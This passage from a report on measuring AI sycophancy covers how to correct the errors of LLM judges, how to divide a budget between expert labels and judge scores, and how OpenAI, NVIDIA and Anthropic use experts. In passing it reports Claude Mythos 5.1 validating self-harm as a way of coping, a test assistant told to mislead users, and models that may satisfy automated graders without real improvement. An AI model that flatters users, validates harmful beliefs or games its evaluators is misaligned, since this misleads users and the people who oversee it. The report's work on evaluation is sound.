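When the true rate of sycophancy is 10%, most of the replies the judge flags are acceptable, because acceptable replies outnumber sycophantic ones nine to one and so give more opportunities for error. The judge's errors also make differences between models look smaller. If a team cut its assistant's sycophancy from 10% to 5%, the rate measured by the judge would fall from 25% to 22%.

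Dorner and colleagues show how little agreement guarantees. A judge that agrees with experts 90% of the time can be biased by as much as 10 points in either direction. If it overrates one model and underrates another, it can reverse their order even when their true rates differ by nearly 20 points. High agreement doesn't guarantee any useful information either. When 10% of replies are sycophantic, a judge that flags one reply in ten at random agrees with the experts 82% of the time. It also reports the right rate, but its correlation with the experts is zero. (Kappa would expose this judge because it subtracts chance agreement.)

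However, kappa doesn't show how much a judge's errors bias the measured rate. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, the judge had a kappa of 0.78 against human consensus on 73 responses. It raised no false alarms but missed three of the nine sycophantic responses, so it undercounted sycophancy by a third despite agreeing with people 96% of the time. The judge in *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how stored memories affect models, had lower agreement, at 78%, and a kappa of 0.54 on 50 samples. Yet its reported precision and recall imply that it flagged 30 responses where people flagged 31, because its false alarms nearly offset its misses. They would not offset each other at a different rate of sycophancy. If the true rate were 10%, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 32% of responses.

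A biased judge can still reduce the number of expert labels an evaluation needs. The judge in *The Granularity Gap* undercounted sycophantic responses, but consistently enough that, after correction, each human label would be worth about 2.8 labels used without the judge. That estimate rests on only nine sycophantic responses, so it could easily be wrong.

Small validation samples are common. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, four annotators labelled 48 responses. The headline agreement of 82.9% is based on only 35 of them, because it excludes ten responses cut off by the length limit and three on which the annotators split evenly. Its 95% interval runs from about 67% to 92%. For *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, by Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), three expert annotators labelled 140 replies, and GPT-4.1 matched their majority with a kappa above 0.75. The two annotators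 for *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) did not know which model had written a response or how the researchers had accessed it, which is a useful precaution for any team comparing its own versions.

Disagreement among raters also limits what a correction can achieve. The five raters in *The Granularity Gap* had an average kappa of 0.58 when they decided whether a response was sycophantic, but only 0.21 when they scored it from 1 to 5. Physicians' labels would probably be more consistent if the team asked them a yes-or-no question about a specific false claim.

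*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) shows how errors can remain when a team checks an AI judge without correcting its overall results. Two AI judges scored replies from AI tutors, and the researchers reviewed all 530 cases on which the judges disagreed and a random 100 on which they agreed. They overturned 10 of those 100, all from acceptable to sycophantic. Their labels replaced the judges' in the reviewed cases, but similar errors presumably remain in the unreviewed cases on which the judges agreed. With prediction-powered inference, the researchers could have used the random 100 to estimate the number of those errors and add it to the total of sycophantic replies.

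Raw judge scores can also make a false difference look statistically significant. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that, for many agreement measures on numeric scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that even a small systematic bias is easy to detect when a judge has little random error. Arawjo recommends correcting every such comparison with at least 15 human labels, and suggests that a judge is worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. The judge in the table above would be right at 0.4 when half of the replies are sycophantic, and just under 0.2 when a tenth are.

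### Correcting with the judge's error rates

An older correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect screening tests, estimates the judge's two error rates directly. If the judge flags a share $s$ of sycophantic replies and a share $\alpha$ of acceptable ones, it flags a share $q = s\theta + \alpha(1-\theta)$ overall, where $\theta$ is the true sycophancy rate. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{q-\alpha}{s-\alpha}.$$

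With $s = 0.815$ and $\alpha = 0.185$, a reported rate of 24.8% corresponds to a true rate of 10%. But dividing by $s-\alpha$ magnifies every error in the estimates of $q$, $s$ and $\alpha$.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested when using an AI judge saves human labels. Eight models judged one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which gave 56 pairs of judge and tested model. Only six pairs needed fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers. The best was GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, where checking a random sample would have taken 1.45 times as many labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 84% of its verdicts about GPT-5.5, but correcting for its errors would have taken four times as many labels as checking answers directly. No pair saved labels on a similar test with images. The calculation leaves out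 the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to estimate the judge's error rate on each.

The poor result is partly due to the method itself. For the judge in the table above, at a 10% sycophancy rate, Choi and colleagues' formula also puts the requirement at about four times as many labels as scoring by experts alone. With the same judge, prediction-powered inference needs about a fifth fewer labels than experts alone, because it gives the judge's verdicts a weight of only 0.3 and takes most of its information from the experts.

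A team can also use the judge's error rates to decide whether to release a model. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. It converts the limit into the share of replies the judge would flag at that failure rate, then lowers that share to allow for uncertainty. Suppose the medical team will release its assistant only if it can show with 95% confidence that the sycophancy rate is below 10%. It has 300 physician labels, 30 of them on sycophantic replies, and 10,000 scores from the same judge. The 10% limit becomes 24.8% of replies flagged, and the allowance for uncertainty lowers this to 21.0%. An assistant would need a true sycophancy rate of about 4% to have an even chance of passing. With the 300 labels alone, a rate of about 7% would be enough, so here the judge makes the test worse. Feng and colleagues derive how good a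 judge must be for their test to beat one that uses only expert labels, and acknowledge that versions of prediction-powered inference usually have more statistical power. They prefer error rates because these show what is wrong with a judge.

The error-rate formula also works when the calibration sample has an unusual mix of replies, for example because a team deliberately gathered sycophantic ones to see whether the judge catches them. It requires only that the judge's error rates stay the same, whereas a simple average of expert–judge differences would be wrong unless the team reweighted it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the best mix for an accurate judge. If the judge passes 90% of replies and errs equally often on sycophantic and acceptable ones, the sample should contain about one sycophantic reply for every nine acceptable ones, as a random sample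 would. If the judge errs nine times as often on sycophantic replies, the best ratio is one to three.

### Dividing money between judge scores and expert labels

Judge scores are cheap but not always free, so a team on a fixed budget has to decide how many to buy. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) gives a rule for this. Its method fits a curve that predicts the average expert score from the judge's numerical score, and the curve can also adjust for the judge's preference for long responses. The method applies the curve to every response, averages the results, and corrects that average using the differences that remain between the expert scores and the calibrated judge scores.

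Two sources of error remain. The team scores only $n$ responses, which contributes a variance of $\sigma_e^2/n$, and it fits the curve with only $m$ expert labels, which contributes $\sigma_c^2/m$. If a judge score costs $c_S$ and an expert label $c_Y$, the team wants to minimise

$$V = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{m} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad c_S n + c_Y m = B.$$

An extra dollar spent on judge scores reduces the variance by $\sigma_e^2/(c_S n^2)$, and an extra dollar spent on expert labels reduces it by $\sigma_c^2/(c_Y m^2)$. At the best split these are equal, since otherwise the team could gain by moving money from one to the other. Setting them equal gives the square-root rule:

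$$\frac{m}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{c_S}{c_Y}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_c}{\sigma_e}.$$

If an expert label costs 100 times as much as an AI judge's label and the two sources of error are otherwise equal, the evaluation should use a tenth as many expert labels as judge labels, because the best ratio depends on the square root of the relative cost.

Suppose a team tests one model with 1,000 judge scores and 50 expert labels, an expert label costs as much as 16 judge scores, and calibration causes 90% of the variance. Then $\sigma_c^2/\sigma_e^2 = (0.9 \times 50)/(0.1 \times 1{,}000) = 0.45$, and the best ratio of labels to scores is $\sqrt{1/16}\times\sqrt{0.45}$, or about 17 labels for every 100 scores.

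| | Judge scores | Expert labels | Cost, in judge scores | Variance from scoring | Variance from calibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | 1,000 | 50 | 1,800 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Best split | 490 | 82 | 1,800 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The new split cuts the variance by a quarter at the same cost, which narrows the margin of error by about 13%. A simple check is to compare the experts' share of the spending with calibration's share of the variance, because the two are equal at the optimum. In the original split, experts accounted for 44% of the spending and calibration for 90% of the variance, so the team was buying too few expert labels.

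The benefit depends heavily on the 90% figure for calibration's share. Landesberg and Narayan report about 90% for 1,000 prompts with expert labels on 5% of them, but elsewhere they say only that the share is "over 50%" at that labelling rate. If it were exactly 50%, the best split would be 950 scores and 53 labels, and switching to that split would reduce the variance by less than 1%. A team should estimate the share from its own data by refitting the curve several times, leaving out part of the expert labels each time.

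A half-hour physician label at $100 costs perhaps 10,000 times as much as a judge score. With the same variances, the rule then gives about 150 scores per label. For 300 labels, the physicians would cost $30,000 and the roughly 45,000 judge scores would cost $450. The team should therefore score every suitable prompt it has and spend almost all of its money on physicians.

### Checking the calibration on a new model

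A calibration curve fitted to one version's responses may be wrong for the next version, even if the prompts are the same. In the earlier example of hedged agreement, a curve fitted to the policy's replies before training would give too low a rate after training.

Landesberg and Narayan propose checking the judge's calibration on a new model by having experts label about 50 to 200 of the model's responses, then subtracting the calibrated judge score from each expert score. If the average difference is significantly above or below zero, the team should recalibrate the judge or stop reporting absolute scores for that model.

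Landesberg and Narayan tested their method of calibrating an AI judge on about 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, using five versions of an assistant, all built on Llama models. The calibration from the basic version also worked for a copy of it, a version with different instructions and a larger model. It failed for a version told to confuse and mislead users, which the calibrated judge overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate coding test, GPT-4o-mini's predictions about its own programs also failed the calibration check, and Landesberg and Narayan warn against letting a model judge itself without such a check.

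Calibration improved the reported scores much more than the ranking. The usual 95% intervals around raw judge averages contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals did so about 95% of the time. Raw scores already ranked 91% of pairs of versions correctly, and calibration raised this to 94%. The most favourable setting, which used all the prompts and had expert labels on 5% of them, ranked 99% of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything.

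However, the "expert" in the main experiment was GPT-5, and the judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from the same company. The results show that a cheap model's scores can predict an expensive model's scores. If both models overrate the same flattering replies, the calibration will preserve that bias and the check will not detect it. The cost ratio of 16 comes from the prices of these two models.

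The check can also miss a bias that matters. For the judge that is right 81.5% of the time, at a 10% sycophancy rate, the average difference can be estimated to within about 7.5 points with 50 labels and 3.7 points with 200. With 50 labels, an assistant could pass even if the calibrated judge understated its sycophancy by five points. With 200 labels and no judge, the team could measure the rate to within 4.2 points, so a team with enough labels for a sensitive check hardly needs the old calibration. Landesberg and Narayan also note that errors can cancel in the average. For example, the judge might flag too many replies about nutrition and too few about infections.

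### Choosing which replies the experts read

The factor-of-two limit applies when experts label a random sample of replies. A team can also use the judge's scores to choose which replies experts label, as long as it corrects for how it chose them. The simplest way is to group the replies by judge score, have experts label a random sample from each group, and weight each group's result by the total number of replies in that group.

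The table applies this to the same judge when 10% of replies are sycophantic. The judge flags about a quarter of all replies. About a third of the flagged replies are really sycophantic, compared with 2.5% of the unflagged ones.

| How the team chooses its labels | Margin with 300 labels | Labels per version to tell 10% from 13% |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the judge | ±3.4 points | 1,770 |
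| At random, with prediction-powered inference | ±3.1 points | 1,400 |
| In proportion to the size of each group | ±3.1 points | 1,400 |
| Half from flagged replies, half from the rest | ±2.6 points | 1,070 |
| 90% from flagged replies, 10% from the rest | ±4.4 points | 2,970 |

Proportional sampling gives the same precision as prediction-powered inference because both use the same information. Splitting the labels evenly between flagged and unflagged replies does better, because verdicts vary more on flagged replies. But giving too many labels to flagged replies is worse than having no judge at all. If the unflagged three-quarters of the replies get only 30 labels, finding a single sycophantic reply among those 30 raises the estimate by 2.5 percentage points.

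Experiments with real human judgements show the same pattern. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) replayed label collection on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems whose citations people had checked. When items were divided into ten groups by judge score and sampled in proportion to group size, the best simple correction reduced the squared error by only another 1.0–5.3%. Sampling the groups unevenly helped more in some datasets but increased the error in others, where people disagreed more than the judge's confident scores suggested.

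A team could instead label a small pilot sample and direct the remaining labels to where the experts' verdicts vary. Liu and colleagues found that a cautious version of this beat allocation by scores alone for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight preference settings. With this version, the nominal 95% intervals on the question-answering data contained the true value only 88–94% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling and a weighted average of the human labels, which needs neither a pilot nor a fitted correction. Choi and colleagues' results also favour proportional sampling. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and used 200 labels to estimate its accuracy. The typical error was 2.5 points with proportional sampling, about 2.8 with a plain random sample and 4.6 with equal numbers from each group.

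Active statistical inference chooses items for expert labelling at random, but gives a higher chance to those where the judge seems unsure. If an expert labels an item that had a one-in-ten chance of being chosen, the difference between the expert's label and the judge's counts ten times. Liu and colleagues tested a robust version of this method. For 18 of the 19 question-answering systems, it beat an otherwise identical procedure that gave every item the same chance, but it beat the simple proportional method for only four.

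A team that collects labels adaptively may also be tempted to check the results after every batch and stop when they seem good enough, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid however often the team checks. These intervals would suit physicians who label in small batches, because the team could stop early if the assistant proved clearly safe or clearly unsafe.

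*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ranks several models by combining a corrected judge with human comparisons concentrated on the most informative pairs of models. In synthetic tests, this cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. The paper also proves that, when the judge is imperfect, an evaluation team must keep choosing some comparisons at random. Random selection also guards against errors the cheap judges share.

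Choosing which items experts label can also help when the team only wants to know how far to trust its judge. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, proposes seven ways to choose them, with clinical text as a motivating case. The best made estimates of expert–judge agreement up to 41% more precise than random sampling did. But agreement with experts doesn't measure the assistant's sycophancy, so a team with few physicians should choose items that help it estimate the sycophancy rate, and calculate the judge's agreement from the same labels.

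## How developers report using their experts

OpenAI, NVIDIA and Anthropic face the same choices as the medical team, but with far more money. All three have published accounts of what their experts produced, though the level of detail varies widely.

### Writing criteria and judging answers

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of 5,000 realistic health conversations. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), 262 physicians practising in 60 countries helped build it, and each conversation has its own physician-written rubric. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. An AI grader decides whether a response meets each one.

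A rubric stays useful when the model changes, whereas a preference between two answers applies only to those answers. A physician on the medical team could write a rubric requiring the answer to say that antibiotics don't act on viruses, and an AI grader could check every later version of the assistant against it. Other developers can use the rubric too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes results on HealthBench, which uses rubrics, 16 months after OpenAI released the test. Clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* took 17.7 minutes per rubric. At that rate, 5,000 rubrics would take about 1,475 hours, roughly as long as the medical team would need for 3,000 careful labels.

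The scores also depend on the grader. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader and compared its judgements with those of doctors. GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. That is a reason to trust the grader, though its scores could still need correcting for bias.

HealthBench rates communication, instruction-following, accuracy, understanding of context and completeness. It was not designed to measure sycophancy, so an answer that sides with a mistaken user loses marks only if it fails a criterion that a physician wrote for that conversation. Average scores can also mislead. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that leading models doubled their average score within a year, but that their worst-case performance was about a third lower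 and their handling of emergencies was still unreliable.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons, for which NVIDIA used more than 6,400 annotators as raters. Those who judged science and mathematics needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. These two groups made about a third of the comparisons. Three to five people independently rated how much better one response in each pair was and explained why in 10 to 50 words. They could search the web but not use language models. The researchers trained reward models on the comparisons, then used those models to train a policy.

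OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped to improve ChatGPT's replies to people showing signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on AI. Each expert did one or more of four jobs: writing ideal responses, analysing the model's responses, rating the safety of responses from different models, and giving general advice. OpenAI does not say whether it used the ideal responses as training examples.

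The project overlaps with sycophancy because one aim was to stop the model affirming unfounded beliefs linked to distress. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model takes the user's fear seriously but says plainly that no aircraft can do this. OpenAI doesn't report responses that affirm such beliefs separately from other undesired responses, so its results don't give a rate of sycophancy.

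### What specialist labels taught a reward model

NVIDIA's results offer some support for buying fewer labels from better-qualified people. A reward model trained only on the 4,918 science and mathematics comparisons scored 78.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models prefer correct answers to subtly wrong ones. One trained only on the 18,638 general comparisons scored 77.1%. On JudgeBench, a similar test, the model trained on general data scored slightly higher, 69.7% against 68.9%. The specialist data worked about as well with roughly a quarter as many comparisons, but the two sets also covered different questions, so expertise may not be the reason.

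The reward model trained on the coding specialists' labels did worst on the tests' coding problems, scoring 65.5% on the coding part of RM-Bench and 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, where guessing gives 50%. Wang and colleagues think this is because they had told annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the tests count only correctness. An expert's label reflects what the developer asked the expert to judge. If the medical team asks physicians which answer is better overall, they will sometimes prefer an answer for its kind tone or thorough explanation, even when the team mainly wants to know which answer is right.

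Using qualified annotators did not remove the bias toward long answers in NVIDIA's tests. The reward model trained on all the English data preferred a short correct answer to a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but to a long wrong one only 59.8% of the time. The drop was much smaller, from 84.7% to 78.3%, for a model trained on the multilingual data, whose annotators only had to be fluent in the language. A preference for agreement could also remain after expert labelling, but NVIDIA did not test for it.

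### Choosing what experts read

Harmful conversations can be too rare for experts to find by reading at random. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 3,000 messages would contain 0.3 of them on average. Even if an automatic detector correctly classified 99% of messages with these signs and 99% of messages without them, only about one in every hundred messages it flagged would be a real case, and clinicians reviewing them would spend nearly all their time on false alarms.

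OpenAI tests its models on conversations selected because they are likely to produce a bad response, and warns that error rates on these conversations don't represent ordinary use. HealthBench also chose conversations for difficulty. Some were synthetic, and others came from people testing the models' limits.

Selecting for likely failure can include errors that all the cheap judges share, which selecting for disagreement between them would miss. But someone has to recognise the failures first. For medical misconceptions, that would probably mean asking physicians to list the false beliefs they hear most often and writing conversations around those beliefs.

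### When experts disagree

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. OpenAI calls this fair reliability, but how far it exceeds chance depends on the share of responses that were undesirable, which OpenAI didn't give in its announcement. If half were undesirable, kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If a fifth were, it would be 0.09 to 0.28, not far above chance.

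A simple model shows what this means for a test. Suppose each response has a right verdict, and each clinician independently reaches it with probability $q$. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

Agreement of 71–77% implies that each clinician is right about 82–87% of the time. A majority of three would be right about 92–95% of the time.

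Errors like these distort the measured rate in the same way as an AI judge's errors. If physicians are right 85% of the time and the assistant's true sycophancy rate is 10%, single verdicts would put the rate at 22%. Majority verdicts from three physicians would put it at about 15%, but would use three times as many labels. With single verdicts, a fall in the true rate from 10% to 5% would appear as a fall from 22% to 18.5%. Clinicians' disagreement is therefore unlikely to have created the improvements OpenAI reported, and may have hidden part of them. (The model doesn't apply where clinicians hold different views about good care and no single verdict is right.)

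NVIDIA filtered out disagreement between annotators. For each pair of responses, the researchers kept only the three ratings that were closest together. They dropped the whole pair if those three were still more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3, or if any annotator thought neither response was valid. Agreement in the remaining data was very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, partly because of this filtering.

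This approach suits a dataset in which most disagreement comes from carelessness or taste. It is riskier when few annotators notice an error. If four annotators like an answer that agrees with the user and a fifth sees that the user is wrong, the procedure will usually discard the fifth rating and keep the pair. The medical team could instead have another physician read the written reasons whenever one verdict differs sharply from the rest.

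### Who judges sycophancy at Anthropic

Anthropic relies heavily on written principles. In its constitutional AI method, introduced in 2022, a language model compares responses against such principles, and its choices replace some human preference labels. The September 2026 system card says that training after the first stage aims at the values in Claude's constitution, which now sets out these principles. It also says that crowd workers hired through outside platforms select preferred responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next models' system card, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences in the section on training.

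AI models do most of the sycophancy testing. In an automated audit, two versions of Claude Mythos 5 ran about 4,100 investigations of each model tested, based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. Mythos 5 then scored every transcript for sycophancy (unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition) and several dozen other traits. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than its earlier models.

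Anthropic warns that such scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the judge scores every transcript on nearly every trait, even those with little relevance to the scenario. The audit therefore doesn't estimate how often the model is sycophantic in ordinary use. Anthropic also lists very long conversations among the audit's blind spots, and sycophancy can develop under repeated pressure from a user. In its account of the audit, Anthropic doesn't compare the judge's sycophancy scores with human or expert labels, so there is no outside check on whether the ranking of models is right.

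Experts have a clearer role in Anthropic's tests of harmful requests and mental health. The company's internal policy experts describe a simulated user's character, aims and tactics, and a Claude model plays that user over several turns. One description can produce many conversations, which saves expert time much as a rubric does. Physicians on the medical team could do the same by describing a patient who is sure that antibiotics cured their last cold and objects each time the assistant disagrees.

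The policy experts also read transcripts, and in conversations about self-harm they found a problem close to sycophancy. Mythos 5.1 discouraged self-harm, but in the same responses it tended to validate it as a way of coping by acknowledging that it could bring relief. Before launch, Anthropic partly fixed this by adding instructions telling Claude not to describe self-harm as effective, even when the user says it is. Anthropic describes a similar combination of training and product changes in its post on protecting users' well-being.

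Here the experts' reading led to a change before release, unlike the testers' doubts about GPT-4o. The case also shows that an evaluation can change behaviour without supplying training data. But standing instructions protect only the products that use them, so developers who build on the model directly have to add their own, as Anthropic advises.

### Training and testing to the same standard

OpenAI reported both clinicians' ratings and automated scores for its October 2025 update. The table restates the automated scores as the reduction in responses that did not comply with OpenAI's guidelines.

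| Subject of conversation | Fall in undesired responses, rated by clinicians | Fall in non-compliant responses, scored automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 94% |

The automated tests show larger improvements in every row, but they compared the new model with the previous GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. Clinicians' random errors would also make their figures smaller. More worryingly, the model may have learned to satisfy the automated tests in ways that clinicians value less. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, and used them to train the model and track its performance. Anything missing from a guide will therefore be missing from both the training and the automated score.

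The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and could notice such gaps. They were not fully independent either, since OpenAI also had outside experts review its definitions and policies. OpenAI doesn't say whether the clinicians who rated responses had also written ideal ones. The medical team could avoid this overlap by having some physicians write ideal answers and others judge the finished assistant.

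Anthropic's crowd workers contribute to both training and safety evaluation, but the system card does not specify whether the same people do both. NVIDIA's annotators supplied only training data in this project, and the researchers tested the results on public benchmarks. This kept training and evaluation separate, but nobody with the annotators' qualifications judged the final policy's answers.

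### One-off projects and continuing work

| Project | Experts | What they produced | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | Rubrics, and judgements for checking the grader | Evaluation |
| OpenAI's sensitive conversations | More than 170 clinicians | Ideal responses, analyses, ratings and advice | Evaluation and guidance for training |
| HelpSteer3 | Specialists among more than 6,400 annotators | Comparisons with short reasons | Reward data |
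| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Internal policy experts | Simulated users and transcript reviews | Evaluation, leading to new instructions |

HealthBench and HelpSteer3 are finished datasets that anyone can reuse, while OpenAI's clinical work continues. OpenAI drew the 170 clinicians from a standing network of nearly 300, and it has worked with that network to build internal tests for new models. In a post about recognising risks that emerge over time, OpenAI refers to more than two years of collaboration with mental health and safety experts.

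Continuing work matters most for preference labels, because a policy's answers change as it trains. In *Preference Data*, Lambert recommends collecting comparisons on answers from the current family of models, though he says the need for this is poorly documented. NVIDIA's experience suggests that it is not essential. The answers in HelpSteer3 came from 17 models, none of them the Llama model that the researchers later trained. Training with the reward model from the English data still raised the Llama model's score from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a test built from difficult user requests that measures general quality, not sycophancy.

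Lambert says a typical small contract for preference data costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer uses the first weeks to refine the instructions and usually discards more data from those batches than from later ones. The buyer aims to see the data improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert thinks developers have probably wasted millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model.

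A team with only 3,000 physician labels can't waste them like that. If it bought them in six batches of 500 and had to discard half of the first two, it would lose a sixth of its supply. It could instead start with 50 pairs, have two physicians judge each one, and rewrite the instructions wherever the physicians had understood the task differently.

Lambert also advises having the training code, evaluation tools and plans for using the data ready before collection starts, because labels that a team can't use right away often become outdated. So the medical team needs a working test before it buys most of its training labels. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert gives another reason to test the policy itself. A more accurate reward model does not always train a better policy, so he calls the reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

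None of these developers reports how it divides expert time or money between reward data, selecting items, correcting scorers and evaluation. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how many clinicians did each job or how long they spent on it. The number of comparisons in HelpSteer3 covers one dataset rather than all of NVIDIA's use of experts. Lambert says even the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.
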